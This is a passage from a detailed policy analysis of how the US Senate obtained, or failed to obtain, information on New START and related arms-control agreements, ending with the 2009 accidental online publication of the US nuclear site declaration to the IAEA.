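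The newspaper said the report contradicted testimony by Clinton and Robert Gates. The words it quoted from Clinton are still defensible, because she denied a secret deal and a plan to limit defences. The draft was unsigned and ruled out limits, so it was neither. Crowley's denial is harder to defend, unless the administration had dropped the draft by October. Either way, senators who asked in June about an agreement did not receive a full answer.

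Dodge and Graham concluded that the Senate now needed the full New START record, to see what the negotiators had told Russia about these other talks. The record might have mentioned them, but Tauscher and Ryabkov were negotiating separately, so a senator could have read all of it without finding the draft. Reif had already accused the June article of confusing the two sets of talks.

### How the arguments held up

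The administration and its supporters had three main reasons for withholding the record:

1. Negotiators will be less frank if they expect senators to read their notes.
2. A large and disorderly file gives opponents endless material for delay.
3. The notes are one-sided, so they cannot show what Russia agreed to.

Gottemoeller warned of a "chilling effect" on future diplomacy, and the Foreign Relations Committee had expressed a similar fear in 1988. The senator in The New York Review of Books thought that opening the INF record would disrupt the talks on long-range weapons. But the administration opened it, and Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START three years later, so openness evidently did not prevent another treaty. It may still have made delegates more guarded, which would be hard to detect from outside. The committee also warned about senators coming to expect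 every important record, and releasing only part of one would do less to create that expectation.

The evidence on delay is mixed. The same senator warned that the INF Treaty was probably "dead" if colleagues insisted on examining the whole record. They got access, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, less than six months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. But if hardly anyone opened the volumes, this was a weak test of whether examining the record causes delay. The ABM dispute supports the warning more strongly because, according to Reif, documents were still arriving 17 months after the Senate won access. Releasing only the missile defence material would have been less of a burden in 2010, since officials had already had to go through it to write their summary.

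The American notes are indeed one-sided, but McCain and his colleagues wanted to know what American negotiators had told the Russians, and the notes are good evidence of that. They are imperfect evidence, because a delegate who made an improper promise might have left it out.

Senators who wanted the record relied on three premises of their own:

1. The Senate shares the treaty power with the president, so it should be able to see the evidence behind a treaty.
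2. A summary by officials who want the treaty approved may leave out awkward facts.
3. Negotiators may have given Russia an assurance that the Senate did not know about.

The premise that the Senate has an equal role was strongest in 1986, when the executive was using the secret record to overturn what senators had approved. It was weaker in 2010, because senators had received briefings during the talks and had questioned both negotiators in a closed hearing. The Senate's share in the treaty power also doesn't determine how many of the executive's working papers it should see. But the administration was asking senators to believe that the record contained no secret deal, so they had some claim to check it.

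Experience supports the distrust of summaries. Sofaer's account of the 1972 hearings was wrong, even though the hearings were on the public record. In 2010 officials answered questions about the Tauscher–Ryabkov talks without volunteering that a draft agreement existed. Neither episode shows that the summary of 3 August was inaccurate, but both were good reasons to compare it with the originals.

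Senators were right that the administration had not told them everything about its dealings with Russia, but neither the leaked report nor the wording that the State Department released supported the suspicion that it had traded away missile defences in a secret promise. The report revealed a draft agreement on cooperation, and the released wording ruled out limits on missile defence.

Shultz's 1986 arrangement would have suited McCain's request fairly well. A few senators and cleared staff could have read the original papers on missile defence and checked the summary against them, while the rest of the record stayed closed. Obama instead gave another assurance in his *Letter to Senate Leadership on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Missile Defense* (2010), written four days before the final vote. Under the 1988 condition, anything a president tells the Senate about a treaty's meaning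 to win its consent can bind later presidents, so such a letter could carry more legal weight than the negotiators' notes.

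## Late intelligence and the closed Senate session

Senators had spent the summer of 2010 pressing for documents they already knew existed. On 15 September, the day before the Foreign Relations Committee was due to vote on New START, the intelligence agencies told the Senate about a new, classified concern over Russian conduct. The committee voted anyway, and in December the full Senate discussed secret evidence behind closed doors. In 2014, after reports that Russia had broken a different arms control treaty, several Republicans said the administration should have told the Senate more before the vote.

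### The committee meeting of 16 September

James Risch, an Idaho Republican, tried to stop the vote soon after John Kerry opened the meeting. Collina reports in *Senate Committee Approves New START* that Risch said the agencies had brought the committee "some very serious information that directly affects what we're doing here". Risch thought the information raised the question of whether the committee should go ahead at all, and he later told a reporter that it concerned Russian cheating on arms control agreements. The Council for a Livable World, which supported the treaty, wrote that a secret intelligence report had reached the Senate in the previous 24 to 48 hours.

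According to The Washington Times (2010), Kerry said he took the matter seriously but urged Risch not to discuss it in open session. Kerry had briefed members and staff the day before, and had consulted Vice President Biden before deciding to proceed. He said the agencies had concluded that the information "in no way alters their judgment" about the treaty, and that they would examine it further before the full Senate voted. Democrats held 11 of the committee's 19 seats, so Risch had little hope of forcing a delay. The committee approved the treaty 14 to 4.

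Kerry's answer dealt with only part of the objection. The agencies could say whether the information changed their estimate of how well they could monitor Russian forces, but senators also had to decide whether a country that might be breaking one agreement was a suitable partner for another. The committee had about a day to make that political judgement.

The information evidently did not alarm everyone who heard it. Bob Corker had announced his support for the treaty on 14 September, before the briefing, and did not withdraw it. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons analyst, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *A Curious Sort of Leak* (2010) that 14 senators had seen the same material as Risch and still voted yes. Lewis suspected that ominous hints helped the treaty's opponents more than the details would.

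Some of the 14 may not have seen it. Brian McKeon, who had been one of the administration's main contacts with the Senate on New START, told a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2014) that the agencies had briefed senior staff from three committees and from the offices of the Senate's leaders. He was relying on a former colleague's account, and the agencies may have briefed senators separately. But some senators may have voted based on an aide's summary.

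Senator Jim Risch asked for a delay but apparently little else. The committee considered nine amendments that day, three of them his, and none required a report on the new intelligence. In *Risch Rejects New START* (2010), he objected to the treaty's effects on missile defence and conventional weapons, its weak verification and the slow supply of documents. He could not describe the intelligence in public, but he could have proposed a classified report on Russia's compliance with its other treaties without revealing anything.

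On 29 September James Clapper, the new director of national intelligence, gave a briefing for all senators, mainly about the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). McKeon said Clapper also raised the mid-September issue, which "implicated possibly New START, possibly INF" (the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles). The next day Corker said, "I'd already heard everything." Senators who attended the briefing had 12 weeks to ask further questions before the final vote.

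### The session in the Old Senate Chamber

Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, said that "a number of Senators" had requested a closed session, but he did not name them (*Order of Business*, Congressional Record, 19 December 2010). He scheduled the session a day ahead, and security staff had already cleared the Old Senate Chamber, the room in the Capitol that the Senate used until 1859.

Reid set out the timetable the next morning in the Congressional Record. The Senate would stop its public debate at 1:30 p.m. to give security staff half an hour for a final sweep. Senators would meet in secret from 2 p.m. for as long as they needed, and then return to their usual chamber for open debate.

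Unlike the reading rooms and committee hearings, the closed session let members of different committees quote the NIE to each other and argue about its wording, which they could not do in open debate. But it came only two days before the final vote, which left little time to follow up on anything they learned.

The Washington Times (2010) reported that senators had discussed secret assessments of verification and other parts of the treaty, and that Clapper's office had produced a new NIE earlier in December. If so, senators had at most three weeks to read it and compare it with the June estimate. Dianne Feinstein said after the session that "without the treaty we go blind", much as she had already argued in open debate.

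No senator seems to have publicly attributed a vote to the session. Lamar Alexander, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, announced his support for the treaty the next day. He gave a general reason, that Americans would be "safer and more secure" with it (*U.S. Senate Support Builds for New START*, The Moscow Times, 2010).

Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, explained her support on the day of the session in a speech printed in the Congressional Record under the heading *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010). She cited classified briefings, seven Armed Services hearings and a meeting with Rose Gottemoeller. In a letter of 3 December, she had also written that the administration's explanations of the new verification methods "have helped to assuage my concerns". This is fairly good evidence that briefings could win a vote, but Collins was describing months of work, and her letter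 does not show how much of the explanation was secret.

Other senators had made up their minds before the closed session. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had announced his opposition over the weekend. Thad Cochran, another Republican, had told a Democratic colleague that he would vote yes. Obama and Hillary Clinton were also telephoning Republicans that day, so it is hard to separate the effect of the session from that of the calls.

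The session did not produce a majority for stronger verification. That evening the Senate rejected an amendment to increase the number of inspections, and it later defeated a verification amendment from Jon Kyl by 63 votes to 30, according to Isaacs and Reif. On 21 December senators voted 67–28 to end debate. The Congressional Record lists 11 Republicans among the 67.

### How Russia disguised its missile tests

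The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles starting at a range of 500 kilometres, but did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. In July 2014 the State Department formally found that Russia had violated the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had hidden the violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes two kinds of test:

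1. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty permitted this if Russia meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft.
2. Russia flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. Taken alone, this looked like a test of a short-range missile that the treaty did not cover.

Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. To recognise the violation, American analysts had to establish that both kinds of test used the same missile. They could therefore have observed a launch in 2008 without recognising it as part of a violation until years later.

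Public accounts differ on what the agencies knew in 2010 and when they told Congress:

- The Moscow Times' *U.S. Suspects Russia of Violating Nuclear Armament Treaty, Report Says* (2014) summarised a New York Times article, based on unnamed officials, that dated the tests from 2008.
- The Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States had noticed activity that raised concerns about INF compliance as early as 2008, and that the Obama administration began to mention the concerns to members of Congress in late 2011.
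- McKeon said the agencies had raised an issue that possibly involved the INF Treaty in September 2010.
- Gottemoeller told a congressional hearing in December 2015 that the government had "no information or indication in 2008" of a violation, and that this information "emerged in 2011". PJ Media's *Russia's INF Treaty Violations Pose Potential Threat to U.S., Congress Told* (2015) quoted her remarks.

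These accounts can mostly be reconciled if the agencies saw unexplained tests from 2008 and in 2011 connected them to a banned missile. The September 2010 briefing is harder to fit in, because it may have concerned the same missile before analysts understood it, or another Russian weapon. Schneider and Jacobson (2014) reported in *Admin. Official* that McKeon had described a warning about INF violations, but his actual words did not specify whether the problem involved the INF Treaty or New START.

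The Congressional Research Service treated Coats's account as confirming that the United States had noticed the activity by 2008. However, the remarks it quoted are about Russia's programme, which Coats thought had probably begun by the mid-2000s, and do not establish when American analysts noticed it.

### The accusations of 2014

Republican senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte wrote to McKeon, whom Obama had nominated for a senior Pentagon post, on 20 February 2014, three weeks after the New York Times article. They asked whether he had known in 2010 of possible INF violations, and whether he thought the Senate had known.

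McKeon's reply reached the Armed Services Committee at about 8 p.m. the night before his confirmation hearing. It was classified at codeword level, which restricts a document to people cleared for a particular secret subject. Wicker complained that he could not question him about it in public. McKeon apologised and said that officials had to coordinate such letters with "about 50 people". That may well explain the delay, but as a result neither senator could test his answers in the open hearing.

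Ayotte asked whether the September 2010 briefing had included everything the agencies then knew about possible INF violations. McKeon declined to answer in open session but said he had addressed the matter "in great detail" in his three-page letter. That letter probably contains the best available answer to her question.

On 6 March Wicker and Ayotte wrote that they were "convinced" the administration had failed to inform the Senate of a possible serious breach of one treaty while asking it to approve another. The Arms Control Association's *Gottemoeller Confirmed by Senate* recounted that Risch, Marco Rubio and John Cornyn had already accused Gottemoeller of delay in telling the Senate about Russian violations. The Senate confirmed her as under secretary of state by 58 votes to 42, also on 6 March.

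In May ten Republican senators asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate whether Gottemoeller had been unaware of the concerns in 2010 or had chosen not to present them (Jacobson, 2014, *GOP Calls on State IG to Investigate Knowledge of Russian INF Violations*). They also complained that none of the department's annual compliance reports had mentioned the possible violations. Wicker and Ayotte made a similar request to the Pentagon's inspector general.

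Some of the accusers had sat on the Foreign Relations Committee in September 2010. Wicker voted against New START at the meeting where Risch raised the new intelligence. Risch, John Barrasso and James Inhofe also voted no that day, and all three signed the letter to the inspector general in 2014. They could argue that the warning of Russian cheating was incomplete, but they could hardly say that the committee had received none. This did not apply to Ayotte, who entered the Senate after the New START vote.

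Six Republicans voted to confirm Gottemoeller, including Corker and Johnny Isakson, who had both supported New START in committee the day after the briefing. They evidently did not believe she had seriously misled them. But having voted for the treaty in 2010, they also had some reason to defend how the administration had presented it.

### Withheld, not yet assessed, or not acted on

To show that the administration withheld information, the critics would need evidence that officials had relevant intelligence in 2010 and kept it from senators. The reports of suspicious activity in 2008 and McKeon's refusal to answer Ayotte leave this possible. The September briefing is evidence against the idea that officials hid Russian misconduct to protect the treaty, because the agencies volunteered awkward news the day before an important vote and Clapper then repeated it to senators from every committee.

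The evidence better supports the explanation that the agencies had not yet worked out what Russia was doing. Russia had designed its tests to mislead them, McKeon described an issue that did not clearly fall under one treaty, and the formal finding came almost four years after the briefing.

Ayotte replied that Congress should hear about a possible violation even while analysts are unsure what they have seen. The administration itself did not always wait for certainty. It began raising the matter with Russian officials in May 2013, more than a year before its formal finding, according to the New York Times article quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026). Analysts have many suspicions that come to nothing, and senators would soon stop reading if they received every one. But the threshold for telling senators about a suspicion should be lower than usual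 when the Senate is considering a treaty with the country involved.

The administration's public reporting after the vote is harder to defend. The institute, whose account is critical of the administration, noted that the unclassified compliance report of August 2012 did not address concerns that Congressman Turner had raised. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had been discussing the INF problem with some members of Congress for months. This came too late to affect the New START vote, but it meant the public and many legislators learned of the problem from a newspaper in 2014.

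Some evidence also suggests that senators failed to act on what they did receive. Fourteen weeks passed between the first briefing and the final vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained that its resolution set out what the president had to do if Russia seriously violated New START, but that condition did not cover the INF Treaty. Senators may have considered the warning and reasonably accepted the agencies' view that it did not affect New START. Even so, they could have required a classified report on the unresolved issue within six months of ratification. This condition would not have delayed the treaty or needed Russia's agreement, and the administration would have had to give the Senate an answer in 2011.

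## What the Senate was promised after ratification and what it received

Senators did not require a report on the September intelligence, but they made many other reporting requirements conditions of their consent. Those conditions gave them leverage they had lacked in the summer. The administration could refuse a request for the negotiating record, but Obama could not ratify the treaty without accepting the resolution's conditions.

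### What the resolution required

The U.S. Senate (2010) made its 14 conditions "binding upon the President". Its declarations only "express the intent of the Senate", and those on briefings say what the Senate "expects". These were the main provisions that would bring senators information once the treaty was in force:

| Provision | What the executive was to provide | Who would receive it | Binding? |
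|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | Consultation and a report, if Russian violations threatened US national security | The Senate | Yes |
| Condition 2 | A yearly certification on monitoring, with a report from the second year | The Senate | Yes |
| Condition 4 | Immediate word of a Russian decision to break out of the limits | Foreign Relations and Armed Services | Yes |
| Condition 8 | Consultation at least 15 days before the Bilateral Consultative Commission considered certain changes | The two leaders of Foreign Relations | Yes |
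| Condition 10 | An implementation report by 31 January each year, from 2012 | Foreign Relations and Armed Services | Yes |
| Condition 12 | A yearly report on efforts to reach an agreement on tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons | Foreign Relations and Armed Services | Yes |
| Declaration 1 | Missile defence briefings at least twice a year | Foreign Relations and Armed Services | No |
| Declaration 6 | Compliance briefings at least four times a year | Foreign Relations and Armed Services | No |

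Condition 2 required the president to certify each year that national technical means, together with the treaty's own verification measures, were enough to monitor Russian compliance effectively and give timely warning of preparations for breakout. An accompanying report had to explain how the agencies would use their sensors and analysts, and include a long-term plan that the executive updated every year. The executive could classify the whole report.

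Condition 10, on verification, required the president to report what each country had cut, whether Russia was complying, whether any method of scrapping or converting weapons had left doubts, how well the transparency measures had worked, and whether a strategic imbalance endangered the United States. On compliance, the president had to either certify that Russia was complying or discuss in detail what it had done wrong.

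Condition 4 required the president to notify the Senate only after determining, in consultation with the director of national intelligence, that Russia intended to break out of the treaty. Analysts could have watched suspicious activity for years, as they apparently did with the missile that broke the INF Treaty, without the president having to tell anyone under this condition. *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group, overstates the requirement by describing it as a duty to notify the Senate of "any indication" that Russia planned to break out.

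The quarterly briefings were supposed to fill that gap. Officials would describe their efforts to settle compliance disputes with Russia, including the issues they planned to raise at the commission and, within 30 days after a meeting, the issues they had raised. This was the only provision under which senators would regularly hear about a dispute while it was still going on, and one of those the Senate left as an expectation.

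The arguments that autumn hardly changed the reporting provisions. Conditions 2, 4 and 10 and the expectation of four briefings a year have the same wording in the final resolution as in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, approved in September. The full Senate added four conditions in December, but only the one on tactical weapons created another yearly report. Senators had by then heard the new intelligence and met in closed session, but they did not lower the threshold for a breakout warning or make the briefings compulsory.

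The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had modelled conditions 1 and 2 on the Senate's 1996 resolution on START II. That treaty never entered into force, so the Senate had probably never seen the yearly certification in practice.

None of these provisions named the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its members could see the monitoring reports under condition 2, which went to the whole Senate, but the resolution gave them no right of their own to the breakout warning or the compliance briefings. The Foreign Relations Committee promised to share material with the National Security Working Group "to the extent possible". The House of Representatives was not a recipient.

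### The first certification

Obama (2011) certified on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty entered into force, that the United States could monitor it effectively. The certification repeated the wording of condition 2 almost exactly and gave no reasons. The Senate had asked for an explanatory report only with the later certifications, so senators would receive the long-term monitoring plan about a year after the treaty became binding.

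The certification also did not settle the argument between Feinstein and Bond, because Obama certified the monitoring of the treaty's provisions as a whole and did not distinguish between missiles and warheads.

On the same day, Obama sent a report on conventional prompt global strike, the planned long-range non-nuclear weapons, to the two leaders of both the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. Condition 6 required this report before the treaty took effect, so the Senate received the information on this subject in time.

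Obama delegated the task of writing the annual implementation reports to the secretary of state in November 2011, and the secretary passed it to the under secretary for arms control that December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). From 2014 the under secretary was Rose Gottemoeller, so the treaty's chief negotiator had the authority to tell the Senate whether Russia was complying with it.

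### Fifteen annual reports

Fifteen implementation reports were due between January 2012 and January 2026. NTI says that the State Department published unclassified versions every year. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) calls them "congressionally mandated public annual reports", but condition 10 only required the president to send a report to two committees, and the department chose to publish the unclassified versions.

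For most of the treaty's life, the department found that Russia was complying. The January 2016 report certified Russian compliance and found no strategic imbalance, as quoted by Kristensen (2016), a nuclear weapons researcher at the Federation of American Scientists. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *New START compliance* (2021) noted that the January 2020 report also confirmed compliance. In 2021 the department certified compliance again despite "implementation-related questions" that it did not specify, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported. It certified compliance again in 2022, according to Schneider's *Trust Without Verification* (2022).

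| Report due | Finding on Russia | When the public text appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | In compliance | January |
| January 2020 | In compliance | January |
| January 2021 | In compliance | After 23 March, apparently in April |
| January 2022 | In compliance | Before September |
| January 2023 | Could not certify compliance | 31 January |
| January 2024 | Could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit | Unclear |
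| January 2025 | Could not certify compliance; Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit | Dated 17 January |
| January 2026 | Probably no public report by late February | |

The department clearly published the 2021 report late. On 23 March, seven weeks after the deadline, the European Parliamentary Research Service still described the January 2020 report as the latest one available. The deadline was for sending the report to the two committees, however, and they may have received it before it went online. The resolution set no penalty for sending or publishing the report late.

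The other promises are harder to audit because the executive could keep the monitoring reports entirely secret and gave the briefings in private. NTI writes that members of Congress used the reports to "stress test administration thinking" in such meetings, so some briefings took place, but this does not establish that the committees received four a year.

Condition 12 required the president to report each year on why the United States and Russia had not yet reached an agreement on tactical weapons. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate limits on these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the committees were due a report explaining the same failure every year until the treaty expired.

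### How the finding of noncompliance reached Congress

The two governments had agreed to stop inspections and commission meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused. Russia also called off a commission meeting planned for that November in Egypt.

On 31 January 2023, the day it was due, the State Department published its annual report and sent it to Congress. The department wrote that the United States "cannot certify the Russian Federation to be in compliance", as the Arms Control Association reported. The main reason was Russia's refusal to allow inspections.

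Condition 10 worked well here because the executive had to certify or explain by a fixed date, so it could not leave out an awkward subject. By contrast, the department's public compliance report of August 2012 had left out the suspected breach of the INF Treaty.

But senators could learn less about American monitoring from the certification than they might have assumed. There were no inspections in 2021 or 2022, yet the department certified compliance for 2021 and not for 2022. The difference was mainly legal, because both governments had agreed to the pause in 2021, while in 2022 Russia was breaking an obligation. A senator who read only the verdict could have concluded that American knowledge of Russian warheads had suddenly worsened, when inspectors had not counted any for more than two years.

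The annual cycle was also slow. A dispute that began in August would not appear in a required report until the following January, unless the president decided it threatened national security. The committees had to rely on the quarterly briefings to hear about it sooner.

### What the reports contained once the data stopped

Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its data update in March and stopped sending notifications on 1 June, so neither side was keeping the treaty database current.

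The State Department's confidence then declined. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quoted a report that found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of 1 July 2023, but warned that American confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia did not resume verification. By January 2025, the State Department had "high confidence" only that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times.

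The report on 2024 formally met condition 10, but parts of it were nearly empty because Russia was not providing data. The section on reductions listed six American land-based missiles and the first stages of eight submarine missiles, with the method used to eliminate each. The department could give no totals or reductions for Russia. It also had no missile-test data to assess, because the two governments had not met to agree on an exchange.

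The department also said it had lost the base inspections, the notices of missiles going in and out of service, and Russia's twice-yearly updates, which had included the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base as well as the national totals.

Bond claimed in 2010 that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. The 2025 report supports him on precision, because the department conceded that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections and data restored. It also supports Feinstein on how much the inspections and data added to satellite monitoring, because the department called them "uniquely valuable" and became unable to judge compliance with the limit only after Russia had stopped them.

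The public learned more from this report than it had from the assessments of 2010. The report included a level of confidence, an estimate of how close Russia was to the limit and an admission that Russia might have exceeded it. The department put further information about its findings in a classified annex. Presumably the annex gave a range for the "small number" and the evidence behind it, which senators would need to judge whether any excess mattered. The Senate Intelligence Committee had done something similar in 1992, when it published its conclusions and kept the supporting detail secret.

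The department added that it had not determined that Russia's violations threatened US national security interests. It cited condition 10 for this test, which actually appears in condition 1. If the president had determined that they did, he would have had to consult the Senate, seek an urgent meeting with Russia at the highest diplomatic level, and report whether the treaty was still worth keeping.

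That judgement seemed to conflict with condition 2, in which senators had written that an inability to monitor Russian compliance "would constitute a threat" to national security. The two are consistent if the United States could still monitor missiles and bombers well and had lost only the exact warhead count. The yearly certification is harder to reconcile, because condition 2 required the president to certify that satellites "in conjunction with" the treaty's verification measures were sufficient, and by 2024 Russia was not carrying out those measures. Unlike condition 10, condition 2 did not let the president explain what had gone wrong instead of certifying. Public accounts do not make clear whether a president kept certifying, or on what grounds.

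### The last deadline and the expiry

The report on 2025 was due on 31 January 2026, five days before the treaty expired, but the State Department probably did not publish it. On 4 February, FDD (2026), a Washington research group, quoted what it called the "latest" report, and the wording matches the report on 2024. The Congressional Research Service was still linking to that report in a briefing it updated on 26 February. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* refers to a State Department report released "last month", which would mean January 2026, but CBS News probably meant the report of January 2025. The department may have sent the committees a classified report. If it did not, the treaty's last full year went unreported.

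Members of Congress do not seem to have complained about this publicly. Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and his colleague Keith Self wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 13 January. They objected that Russia had weakened the treaty's transparency by halting inspections and data exchanges, but did not mention any missing report from their own government. According to Liang, the two Senate committees entitled to the reports held hearings with outside experts, Foreign Relations on 10 December 2025 and Armed Services on 3 February 2026. Republican senators had been quicker to complain about late documents in June 2010, when the executive needed their votes.

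NTI treats the Senate's reporting requirements as having expired with the treaty. The text sets an explicit end only for the report on tactical weapons, which was to continue "for the duration of the New START Treaty" or until there was an agreement. Conditions 2 and 10 have no end date. Read literally, condition 10 would require one more report by 31 January 2027, covering the treaty's final five weeks. But Russia no longer has a treaty to comply with, and a president could reasonably say that the duty had lapsed.

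The State Department's general compliance report continued after New START ended because Congress had required it by statute. It is due by 15 April each year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It goes to both chambers, but it covers commitments that are in force, so it need not include the number of warheads Russia has deployed. The statute also doesn't guarantee that the report will be on time, as the gap between 2005 and 2010 showed.

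Russia said in February 2026 that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Such an informal arrangement may not need the Senate's consent, in which case senators would have no resolution to attach conditions to. The agencies would also have less to report. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* notes that the United States had relied on national technical means since 2023, and that some experts worried about losing the treaty's ban on interfering with those means.

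NTI wants Congress to write new reporting duties into the annual defence authorisation act. If the United States decided to exceed the old limits, for example, NTI would require assessments of the cost, the views of allies, and the likely Russian and Chinese responses. These would help legislators judge an American build-up, but they would not replace the yearly account of what Russia had deployed or how well the agencies could monitor it.

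## Confidential declarations under chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and Iran agreements

The reports on New START came from the US government, which could decide how much of its own work to show senators. Other agreements involve secrets that belong to someone else. A chemical company may have to disclose its production figures, much as newer reporting laws require disclosures from AI developers, and an international agency may hold documents it has promised not to show anyone. Congress has dealt with both problems, with very different results.

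### Company secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention controls many chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses. American companies that handle these chemicals submit declarations to the Commerce Department, and the government passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body. Under a Commerce Department rule, as published by CustomsMobile, the government also gives companies' confidential business information to other member states where the convention provides for it. A company might reasonably worry that this information could reach foreign competitors.

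Congress wrote protections into a 1998 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*. The law bars the government from releasing confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act, which the public can normally use to obtain official documents. It then lists who may still receive the information:

- The OPCW's staff and other member states, under the convention's own confidentiality rules.
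- A committee or subcommittee of Congress with responsibility for the subject, if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing.
- Other federal agencies that need it to enforce the law, and the participants in relevant legal proceedings.
- The public, if the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest.

The exception for committees is generous. The government must provide the information itself, not just a summary, and the minority party can request it without the chairman's agreement. Under a rule like this, John McCain, as the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, could probably have obtained the parts of the New START negotiating record he wanted by writing a letter, instead of relying on an official summary. But a legislator who does not lead a committee or its minority has no right to request the information, and must persuade someone with that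 right to do so.

The committee, its members and its staff may not disclose what they receive unless another law requires or allows it. It is less clear whether they could be prosecuted for doing so. Any "officer or employee of the United States" who wilfully discloses information faces up to five years in prison, but the offence refers to the ban on public release, and the ban on disclosure by committees is in a separate subsection. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. As with classified papers, the main deterrent for a senator is probably political. The law explicitly extends its provisions to the OPCW's employees.

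Companies can object to the publication of their information but have no say over what congressional committees see. Before publishing a company's information in the national interest, the government must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hold a hearing if the company objects. An executive order in the U.S. Code leaves the final decision on publication to the office that represents the United States under the convention, working with other agencies. The notice rule does not apply to requests from Congress, so a company might never learn that a committee had read its file.

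Congress also exempted companies from declaring mixtures that contain less than 10% of a chemical on the convention's second list, or less than 80% of one on its third. These exemptions protect some business information better than any confidentiality rule could, because the government never collects it, but they also leave committees with less to examine.

The U.S. Code requires the president to send the relevant committees a report on inspections every year, in classified and unclassified form. The report must cover the costs to American companies, possible industrial espionage by inspectors, and the names of anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets, along with what the government did about it. A committee can therefore find out whether the treaty is harming companies without reading their declarations. There seems to be no public count of how often committees have asked for the declarations.

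### How a list of nuclear sites reached the internet

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Additional Protocol, the United States gives the agency a yearly declaration of civilian nuclear sites and activities. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to do this, but American officials thought volunteering would help persuade other countries to accept the same rules.

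Under another chapter of *Title 22*, the president must send Congress a list of the sites and activities in the declaration at least 60 days before it goes to the IAEA, with a reason for including each one. The president must also certify that the agencies concerned with national security have examined every entry and that inspections will not expose important secrets. Congress barred classified information from the declaration. The law's one-sentence section on confidentiality exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act but does not cover how Congress should handle it.

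The first declaration went wrong almost at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reconstructed the events in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009):

1. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission marked their contributions "Official Use Only". The Commerce Department combined them with information from private companies, using IAEA software that printed "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" on nearly every page. That label had no legal force in the United States. To add an American one, staff would have had to print, stamp and rescan 266 pages, and they did not.
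2. On 30 April 2009 the State Department sent the draft to the National Security Council, and asked it to treat the contents as "Sensitive but Unclassified". This was a third label, which not every agency used.
3. A White House clerk delivered the draft to the House of Representatives on 5 May with a one-page message from Obama. The message mentioned two of the labels and the Freedom of Information Act, but did not say whether the House could print the document.
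4. The House parliamentarian read the message but not the declaration. He thought the House could publish it because it was unclassified.
5. A House clerk was unsure, locked the document in a safe and asked four offices for advice. A colleague told her she could print it. The House security director suggested asking the IAEA and the White House. An IAEA official in New York said that each country could decide whether to publish its own declaration. She and the White House later disagreed about what its clerks had told her.
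6. On 6 May she sent the document to the Government Printing Office. Staff there proofread Obama's message twice for typing errors and scanned the other 266 pages without reading them. By the next day the whole document was online.

GAO blamed almost everyone involved except this clerk, whom it commended for doing everything in her power. Nobody she asked had both the knowledge to recognise the problem and the authority to stop the printing. The ban on classified information also had the unexpected effect of sending the declaration through the clerks who handle documents that the House normally publishes. The National Security Council sends classified papers directly to cleared committee staff.

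The Federation of American Scientists (2009) found the document and posted it on 1 June. The printing office's inspector general, Ogden (2009), reports in *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites* that on 2 June someone from the Commerce Department's legal office demanded that the printing office take the document down. Staff replied that only the House could order this, and the clerk soon did. The printing office also recalled the paper copies, but in October GAO still found the document on other websites.

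The document contained 14 diagrams of buildings and sites. One showed part of a building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee where the government stored highly enriched uranium, and the text gave the building and vault numbers. Another showed a plutonium storage area in South Carolina. Eleven showed civilian facilities, including a Florida reactor site and its spent fuel building. The document also gave the actual annual production of some commercial plants, while the public had previously known only how much they were licensed to produce.

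Congress had not asked for the diagrams, and the law requires only a list of sites with reasons. Officials included them because they wanted to send Congress a draft identical to the one the IAEA would get. This let legislators see exactly what the government was about to declare, but it also gave the printing office access to the vault number.

They may have had slightly less time than the law required. The final declaration went to the IAEA on 3 July, 59 days after the delivery on 5 May. GAO's timeline puts the delivery on 3 May, but that was a Sunday, and Obama's message was dated 5 May.

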